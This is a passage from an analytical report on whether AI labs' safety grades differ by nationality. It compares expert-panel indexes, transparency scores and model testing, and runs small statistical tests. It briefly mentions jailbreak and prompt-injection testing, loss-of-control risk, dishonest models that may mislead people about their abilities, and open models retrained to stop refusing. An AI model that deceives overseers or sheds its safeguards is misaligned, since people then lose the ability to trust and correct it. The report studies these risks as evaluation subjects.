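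| Z.ai | 0.88 | D to D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- to D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D to F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D to F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | New | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies are all American or American-owned, and they are well ahead of every Chinese company. Below them, the ranking follows nationality less closely. Z.ai and Alibaba rank above xAI and Mistral, and DeepSeek ranks above Mistral.

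Small differences in these scores mean very little. Suppose four reviewers grade a domain and one raises a C- to a C, which is worth 0.3 points. The company's overall score rises by 0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or 0.0125, which is more than Z.ai's lead over Alibaba. A change of that size would barely affect Meta's lead of 0.44 over Z.ai.

The Chinese companies get their best grades on current harms, the domain that relies most on outside safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. Reviewers also considered lawsuits and other documented harms, which lowered several American companies' grades. They marked Meta down over children's safety, including a jury finding that cost it $375 million.

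Z.ai and Alibaba both failed on risk assessment, and reviewers found little of substance to assess. This domain covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release and rewards for finding flaws. A company could still fail if it did all of these without disclosing them.

In safety frameworks, xAI got a D with a published framework, only one grade step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba got without one. Reviewers criticised xAI for thresholds that don't trigger any particular decision, and gave the two Chinese companies a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

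### Why the grades are hard to compare

The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure, because companies control most of the evidence. This disadvantages any company that does safety work without disclosing it. Weighting the domains equally adds to the problem, because the four indicators on safety frameworks count for as much overall as the nine on current harms, and four of the nine companies have no framework to grade.

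Two of the ten information-sharing indicators also suit American and European companies better. One is whether a company filed a report under the G7's Hiroshima Process, and the other is whether it signed the European Union's code of practice. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU, so its companies have less reason to do either. But two indicators in one domain are too few to explain why Chinese companies are so far behind the leaders.

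Answering the institute's survey is itself an indicator, so a company that doesn't reply can lose credit both for not replying and for the evidence it didn't supply. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't reply. Z.ai did, but it scored almost the same as Alibaba. Replying doesn't seem to help much when a company reports that it has no outside testing and no published framework.

Reviewers also had to decide how much weight to give Chinese regulation, because the institute summarized Chinese law without telling them how to weigh it. The summary says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards that aren't yet in force, which are common in China. Reviewers might also disagree about whether a filing requirement is a real safeguard or is irrelevant to weapons or loss of control.

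In their published comments, the reviewers attribute Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment, but also criticise the companies for "complete passivity" in leaving severe risks to the government. The criticism is fair on risk assessment because, according to the institute's summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks. Only one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in China.

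Grade changes between editions need similar care. The winter edition had eight companies, 35 indicators and eight reviewers. The summer edition added Mistral and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel changed slightly. A drop of one step, such as Z.ai's or OpenAI's, could easily come from these differences. xAI's larger drop, from D to F, likely happened because it had stopped answering the survey by summer. In the winter, the Future of Life Institute had praised xAI and Z.ai for sharing more about how they assess risk.

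The index also leaves out most of the laboratories outside the United States and Europe. The institute chose companies mainly by their rank on Arena, a public leaderboard of model quality, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The index does not cover Moonshot or any company from South Korea, Japan, the UAE or Canada.

### Testing the models

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models, so its results depend much less on what developers disclose. When it launched in late 2025, it covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and assessed four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

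For each risk, a model gets a capability score and a safety score. In biology, for example, capability tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and safety tests measure how often the model refuses harmful questions. For loss of control, one safety test measures honesty, on the reasoning that a dishonest model may also mislead people about its abilities or intentions. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index, so a very capable model needs better safeguards than a weak one to get the same risk index.

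A simplified calculation shows the effect, though Concordia AI may weight the scores differently. Let the index be the capability score multiplied by the share of safety points the model missed:

- A strong model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 85 gets 80 × 0.15 = 12.
- A weaker model that scores 50 on both gets 50 × 0.50 = 25, so it is the riskier of the two.
- If the weaker model's developer raises its capability to 70 and leaves its safety at 50, the index rises to 70 × 0.50 = 35, an increase of 40%.

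In its first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Over the previous year, the highest risk index of any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

The results by developer didn't divide neatly between countries.

| Models | Developer | Risk index over the year to late 2025 |
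|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | Low and stable for all four risks |
| Claude | Anthropic | Low and stable for all four risks |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax | Early peaks, then declines for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry |
| Grok | xAI | Sharp rise for loss of control |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | Steep rise for biology |

GPT and Claude were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 on a test of 31 jailbreaking methods. Concordia AI, which works with Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had no obvious reason to favour American companies, so its agreement with the expert panel about the leaders is some evidence that the panel was right.

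More surprisingly, Concordia AI found open-weight models about as safe as closed models overall, with a notable weakness only in biology. Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection had shown a much larger gap. Both findings can be right, because Gray Swan put agents under sustained attack, whereas many of Concordia AI's tests check refusals and resistance to known jailbreaks. Concordia AI's finding also provides little evidence about what happens after someone retrains an open model to stop refusing.

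The capability scores may also be unreliable, because they can depend as much on the evaluator's skill as on the model. Concordia AI's highest score for any model on the Cybench hacking exercises was 40%. CAISI recorded 73.5% for GPT-5, which Concordia AI had also tested. The two organisations may have used different tools, numbers of attempts or selections of exercises. If Concordia AI's tests did not elicit GPT-5's full ability, they also underestimated its risk.

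Newer results suggest that the 2025 pattern may already be out of date. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform could explain some of that rise, but a rise that large could also have changed how the developers rank.

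### Openness about everything else

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models, including many things with no direct connection to severe risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as training data, computing power and water use. Another 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and the effects of that use. Only ten are listed under risks and the measures to reduce them, although a few others, such as risk thresholds and whistleblower protection, also matter for safety.

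The project web page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26. The American average and Mistral's range in this table are calculated from the published scores and group averages.

| Country | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | AI21 Labs | 66 |
| United States | IBM, Writer, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney, xAI | About 43 |
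| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba | 29 |
| France | Mistral | 16–18 |

The American lead depends on two companies. IBM scored 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored about 73. The other seven American companies average about 31, almost the same as the two Chinese companies. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

A company's line of business seems to matter more here than its location. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which took the top three places, all concentrate on business customers, as does Amazon. This somewhat weakens the explanation that Japanese companies disclose less because they deal with customers privately, since business customers can evidently also push a company towards openness. Cohere, which also sells to businesses and scored near the average in 2023, would have been a useful test, but the 2025 edition doesn't include it.

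Publishing weights doesn't guarantee a high score either. Among companies that release open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* distinguishes open weights from transparency, which depends on how much a company tells the public about its practices. For example, a user can download Qwen without learning what data Alibaba trained it on.

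The effort companies put into reporting also affects their scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher.

Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and Anthropic's score fell by 5 points while Mistral's fell by 37. Anthropic already publishes a lot, so the researchers could find most of what they needed without a report. A company that publishes little can lose more points by not submitting one, which may partly explain the low Chinese scores.

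The average score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the researchers had raised their standards, so the drop doesn't show that companies became that much more secretive. The scores are also becoming dated, because they cover DeepSeek's R1, Qwen 3 and Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced.

### Companies whose rank depends on the measure

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index. The table ranks these companies only against one another and marks ties with an equals sign.

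| Company | Published framework | AI Safety Index | Current harms only | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2 | 2= | 3 |
| Google | Yes | 3 | 2= | 2 |
| Meta | Yes | 4 | 5= | 5 |
| Alibaba | No | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| xAI | Yes | 6 | 7= | 8 |
| DeepSeek | No | 7 | 5= | 4 |
| Mistral | No | 8 | 7= | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the first three places in every ranking, and Mistral and xAI are near the bottom. These positions are the best-supported results because the two indexes used different indicators and judges. The indexes aren't fully independent, though, since both rely heavily on what companies publish. Concordia AI's tests, which don't rely on company documents, support the positions of Anthropic and OpenAI, and its finding about Grok is consistent with xAI's low rank.

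DeepSeek's rank changes the most between the two measures, from seventh for safety to fourth for transparency, just ahead of Meta. This is consistent with the company explaining its training in detail but saying little about governance or dangerous capabilities.

The sources also disagree about whether DeepSeek is improving. Its grade from the expert panel fell between winter 2025 and summer 2026, while Concordia AI found that the risk from DeepSeek's models had fallen from an earlier peak. The two assessments cover different periods, and the panel graded the company while Concordia AI assessed its models. A company can train a newer model to refuse more requests without publishing anything about its policies.

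Unlike Meta, Alibaba has no framework and does poorly on transparency, but it does better than Meta on current harms. Meta's higher overall safety grade comes mainly from its framework, testing and governance. Whether Meta is the safer company depends on how much those documents and procedures affect what it releases, and its retreat from its promise to pause is a reason for doubt.

There is much less to compare for laboratories outside the United States, Europe and China. The count of frameworks covers G42, TII, Cohere, Naver and Samsung, but it doesn't measure whether a Falcon model would refuse a dangerous request more reliably than a Qwen model. The count doesn't include the large Japanese companies, and nobody has published grades for their Hiroshima reports.

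## Whether region is a sound way to group laboratories

The three highest-scoring companies in the AI Safety Index are all American or American-owned, and no Chinese company scores close to them. The Chinese companies in the index also publish more of their weights, have fewer chips and answer to a different regulator, and any of these differences could explain more of the gap than nationality does. A label such as "Chinese" or "East Asian" is useful only if it helps a reader who already knows those facts predict what a laboratory does.

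### Six reasons to group by region

Shared law is the best reason to group laboratories by region, but it supports grouping them as "Chinese" rather than "East Asian". Chinese laboratories must all test their public chatbots and file them with the government, while South Korea's duties for frontier models probably don't apply to any Korean model yet, and Japan has no such duties. Even so, Chinese law leaves companies a lot of room to choose their own safety practices. Under the same filing rules, Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and DeepSeek published a technical report on V4 with no section on safety.

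State ties vary a lot between Chinese companies, which weakens them as a reason to group these laboratories together. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that state entities helped fund Z.ai, while DeepSeek came out of a private hedge fund and apparently succeeded with little or no direct state support. China's premier invited DeepSeek's founder to a government meeting only after the V3 model had attracted attention. In 2026 Graylin described DeepSeek as partly state-owned, so its ties to the state may have changed. Abu Dhabi's TII is also state-backed, and by that measure alone it is closer to the Shanghai AI Laboratory than Moonshot is.

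Access to advanced chips separates China from its neighbours more clearly. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, whereas South Korea's government could give Nvidia chips to the teams in its national-model contest. Webster points out that a chip shortage makes it hard to serve users while training the next model, which makes publishing the weights more attractive. Alibaba is a counterexample, since it is China's leading cloud provider and can maintain a large family of models, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai concentrate on one flagship at a time.

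Release strategy is a stronger reason to group Chinese laboratories together. On 4 December 2025, 22 Chinese open-weight models ranked above the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on a leaderboard where users compare models' answers. Mistral had the only other non-Chinese model in the top 25. But companies can change their release strategy without changing region. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models until the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Alibaba kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed in 2026, then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8.

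Language and hiring are reasons to group laboratories by country. KT's Korean test covers local problems such as housing-deposit fraud, and Kimi K2 Thinking repeated official positions more often in Chinese than in English. Meinhardt and colleagues report that China increasingly educates its own AI researchers. These reasons don't support a single East Asian group, because Chinese, Korean and Japanese laboratories don't share a language. But national labour markets aren't closed. ByteDance's Responsible AI researchers worked in the United States, and former Google researchers co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo.

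That leaves culture as the main argument for "East Asian". One version is that companies in the region defer to the state and keep problems private. This would fit Chinese companies that leave thresholds to regulators, and NEC, which tells customers but not the public about incidents. But the argument can be made to fit almost any behavior, since silence can be read as deference and a detailed report as diligence. It also has plenty of counterexamples. Naver took numbers from Google DeepMind, Sakana published its systems' failures in detail, and Mistral, which is French, discloses as little as most companies in East Asia.

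"Non-Western" is an even weaker grouping, because none of the six reasons applies to the whole group. It includes both Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips and an Emirati company that partners with Nvidia. Cohere is Canadian, so it falls outside the group if Canada counts as Western, as it usually does.

### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

The sociology paper *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) argues that once organisations form a field, their attempts to change make them increasingly similar, though the practices they come to share are not necessarily more efficient.

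They described three processes. Coercion is pressure from governments and others an organisation depends on, such as a large customer. Imitation means copying organisations that look successful or legitimate, especially when nobody is sure what works. Professional norms spread through people who had the same training or belong to the same networks.

| Process | Laboratories that should become similar | Evidence to look for |
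|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Those under one regulator, or dependent on one supplier | Changes that follow a law's timetable and cover what it covers |
| Imitation | A leader and those that copy it, in any country | Wording or numbers that appear first at the leader |
| Professional norms | Those with the same advisers or similarly trained staff | The same methods wherever those people have worked |

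Only government coercion directly predicts that laboratories will group by country. There is some evidence of such coercion in China. In winter 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Chinese companies with practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents. On some indicators, this gave them a stronger baseline than Western companies. American companies respond to legal pressure too. In 2026, the institute found that all five American companies in its index had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

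Laboratories can imitate others abroad or in their own country. Naver probably took its sixfold trigger from Google DeepMind, and the 2024 Chinese pledge borrowed wording from the Seoul commitments. Within China, Baidu changed its strategy five months after DeepSeek released R1, and Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such moves partly to competitive pressure from successful open models. Chinese laboratories could therefore become similar without a government order.

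METR's help with G42's framework is an example of professional norms spreading across regions. If this influence is strong, an Emirati company with American advisers should resemble Anthropic more than it resembles TII, and on paper G42 does. Researchers trained in China might instead develop their own norms.

This section uses the theory as a source of predictions, not as evidence. AcaWiki's summary, *The iron cage revisited*, notes that the 1983 paper sets out 11 hypotheses without testing them. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, criticises later research in the same tradition for focusing on how institutions converge and overlooking how they diverge.

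His warning applies to Chinese laboratories, because someone looking for a Chinese norm of silence about safety could easily miss the differences between them. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 had a section on safety evaluations, and DeepSeek later added a 12-page safety report to its paper on R1. For Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, Meinhardt and colleagues mention only reports with detailed benchmark results.

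### A test on eight companies

The scores in the AI Safety Index give a rough measure of how much a company's nationality matters. The calculation uses five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and three Chinese ones (Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but counts as American here because Google owns it. The scores depend partly on what companies disclose, so the result describes differences in grades rather than in safety.

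The first measure is the share of the variance, or spread in the scores, that nationality accounts for. For summer 2026:

1. The American companies average 1.784, the Chinese companies 0.740, and all eight 1.3925.
2. The spread between the two countries is 5 × (1.784 − 1.3925)² + 3 × (0.740 − 1.3925)² = 2.04.
3. The total spread, found by squaring each company's distance from 1.3925 and adding the results, is 4.72.
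4. Nationality therefore accounts for 2.04 ÷ 4.72, or 43%.

The same calculation for winter 2025 gives 1.28 ÷ 3.25, or 39%. The baseline for these shares is 14%, because random labels would account for one seventh of the variance on average.

In summer 2026, the American companies score between 0.65 and 2.66, and the Chinese companies between 0.47 and 0.88. The American companies account for about 96% of the spread that nationality leaves unexplained. Nationality is therefore a fairly good guide to a company's score in this index if the company is Chinese, but a very poor one if it is American. Some of the closeness among the Chinese scores may be artificial, because companies that publish little all get grades near the bottom of the scale.

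The second measure is an exact rank test, which asks how often chance alone would put the Chinese companies so low. In summer 2026 they ranked 5th, 6th and 8th of the eight, and those ranks add up to 19. If nationality had no connection with the scores, the three Chinese companies could occupy any three of the eight places with equal probability, and there are 56 such combinations. Four of them add up to 19 or more:

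- 6, 7 and 8;
- 5, 7 and 8;
- 5, 6 and 8;
- 4, 7 and 8.

The probability is 4/56, or 0.07. In winter 2025 the Chinese companies ranked 5th, 7th and 8th, which adds up to 20. Only two of the 56 possible combinations total 20 or more, so the probability is 2/56, or 0.04.

Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant, and only one of these two is below 0.05. Both are one-sided, so they count only outcomes where the Chinese companies do badly. Also counting equally lopsided outcomes in those companies' favour would double both values. The two editions aren't independent confirmations, because they grade the same eight companies with much the same indicators and reviewers.

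The pattern nearly disappears without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In summer 2026 the three Chinese companies ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th among the remaining five, and those ranks add up to 10. Four of the ten possible combinations of ranks add up to 10 or more, so a total at least that high would have a probability of 4/10 if the order were random.

This shows how much the result depends on three leading companies, but it is only an illustration, because dropping companies based on their scores can produce almost any answer. Removing xAI, the lowest-scoring American company, instead would leave the Chinese companies in the last three of seven places, and the probability would fall to 1/35, or 0.03. With only five companies, the probability can't go below 1/10, even if the Chinese companies rank last.

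Even without these problems, eight companies couldn't settle the matter, because they aren't a random sample. The institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no top-ten model at the time of selection. A different selection could easily change the result. For example, Moonshot, which is not in the index, has published more about its cyber safeguards than DeepSeek has, and including it might have raised the Chinese average.

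Adding Mistral changes these results considerably. It was in the summer index but not in the calculation above, which compared only American and Chinese companies. If Mistral joins the American companies in a "Western" group, the share of variance that region accounts for falls from 43% to 22%, and the rank-test probability rises to 16/84, or 0.19. Putting Mistral in its own European group would raise the share to 53%, but a group with only one member always fits its own score perfectly.

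### Other ways to group the same companies

The same calculation works for groups not based on region. In the table, a company counts as open if it publishes the weights of most of its main models, so Meta is in the same group as the Chinese companies because it publishes Llama's weights.

| Grouping | Winter 2025, eight companies | Summer 2026, eight companies | Summer 2026, with Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
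| Chinese or not | 39% | 43% | 22% |
| Open or closed weights | 62% | 44% | 49% |
| Founded in 2023 or earlier than that | 17% | 39% | 49% |
| Average for random labels | 14% | 14% | 13% |

Openness explains at least as much of the variation in scores as nationality does in every column. In winter 2025 the four open companies had the four lowest scores, though Z.ai was only 0.05 behind xAI. Meta's classification is debatable because a company can open some models and close others. If Meta were counted as closed, the open companies among the eight would be exactly the Chinese ones, so the scores couldn't separate the two explanations. If Mistral were also included, openness would account for 51% of the variation.

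The index includes an indicator for protecting safeguards against fine-tuning, which is much harder for an open model. The grades may partly reflect that difficulty, so they don't prove that publishing weights makes a company careless.

Grouping companies by age did barely better than random labels in winter 2025. Age looks much stronger in the last column because the three companies with failing grades in summer 2026, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023. But choosing 2023 as the dividing line after seeing which companies failed is suspicious. Anthropic is also younger than Z.ai and has three times its score. With so few companies, anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that fits.

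Distance from the capability frontier is harder to test because the measures disagree. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, and by that measure distance largely coincides with nationality. But the December 2025 leaderboard showed Z.ai and Alibaba tied for first place with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. By that ranking, distance explains almost none of the difference in safety scores, because Anthropic's score was more than twice Z.ai's. Distance also doesn't explain xAI's safety score, which was about the same as Z.ai's that winter even though xAI was near the frontier.

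Grouping laboratories by legal duty may work better than it first appears. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. The European code requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A European company can therefore have a framework that the public never sees, much as a Chinese company can have an unpublished security assessment. If the groups are the five American companies and the four others, legal duty accounts for 51% of the summer variance. But dividing the companies by open and closed weights produces the same two groups if Meta is counted as closed, so the two explanations can't be told apart either.

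*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 published frameworks, which allows a separate check of the label "non-Western". G42 scored 24%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%, while nine American or American-owned companies scored between 11% and 34%. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Being outside the United States and Europe accounts for 14% of the variance in scores, compared with 9% for random labels. SaferAI, which produced the scores, had helped write G42's framework, so G42's score may be inflated. Even so, the three frameworks have too little in common to justify a shared label.

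### What would be better evidence

Documents are the easiest place to start. Researchers could collect frameworks, technical reports and launch notes from many laboratories, translate them into one language, remove names and places, and have people from several countries code them without knowing who wrote them. The 65 criteria behind the SaferAI scores are a good basis because the scorers published their reasoning for all 780 judgements. However, the scorers knew which company they were assessing and considered only safety frameworks, which excluded DeepSeek and Alibaba.

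The blinding might fail, since a reference to "core socialist values" reveals the country. Coders should therefore also guess where each document comes from, so that readers can see how often the coders were right. Some coders should also code the original texts, in case the choice between "safety" and "security" as a translation of *anquan* changes the result.

A second study could match releases of similar capability and compare what each developer had tested and published by launch day. Good matches are hard to find. In December 2025, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 1,429 and 1,426 on the user leaderboard, but 40 and 57 on an index that combines ten other evaluations. Researchers should therefore match models on several measures. They should also match on release date, because expectations about safety testing change within months.

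Separating nationality from openness takes four kinds of model:

| | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| American | gpt-oss-120b | Claude or GPT |
| Chinese | DeepSeek or Kimi | The top Qwen 3.6 model |

Testers would give all four the same harmful requests and agent tasks through the developers' own services, with the usual safeguards on. They would then repeat the tests on the open models, running them from the weights alone. The closed Chinese models are especially useful for this comparison, and testers have largely neglected them.

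Researchers can use new laws to test whether coercion shapes what laboratories do. China's planned mandatory standard for agents is a good opportunity, provided they record Chinese laboratories' practices before it takes effect. They could then compare any change with that at similar laboratories in South Korea and Japan over the same period. They should start early, because companies often adjust before a deadline, as American companies did with their frameworks. If only the practices covered by the law changed, that would point to the law rather than to culture as the cause.

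A company that moves its headquarters would be even more informative, because the law would change while most of its staff and habits stayed the same. Such moves are rare, though, and a company might move because it dislikes the rules at home. A more practical case would be a Chinese company that signs the European code. The Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to consider signing it in 2025. If the company's testing soon resembled that of other signatories, its region would have mattered mostly because of the rules it followed there.

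These comparisons need more companies. If region accounted for about a fifth of the variance, a simple comparison would need roughly 17 companies on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 0.05 threshold. That may be feasible, since Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models. Testing many models from a few companies wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because the same staff build a company's models using the same methods.

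Researchers should also state in advance what result would count against regional grouping. The clearest such result would be that country no longer helps predict what laboratories test, publish or withhold once they are matched on capability, openness and legal duties. In the four-way comparison, open and closed Chinese models would then behave like their American counterparts. The samples would have to be large enough to rule out a meaningful gap, because failing to find one among eight companies proves very little. If a similar gap between Chinese and American models remained among both open and closed models, country would help predict behavior even after accounting for openness.
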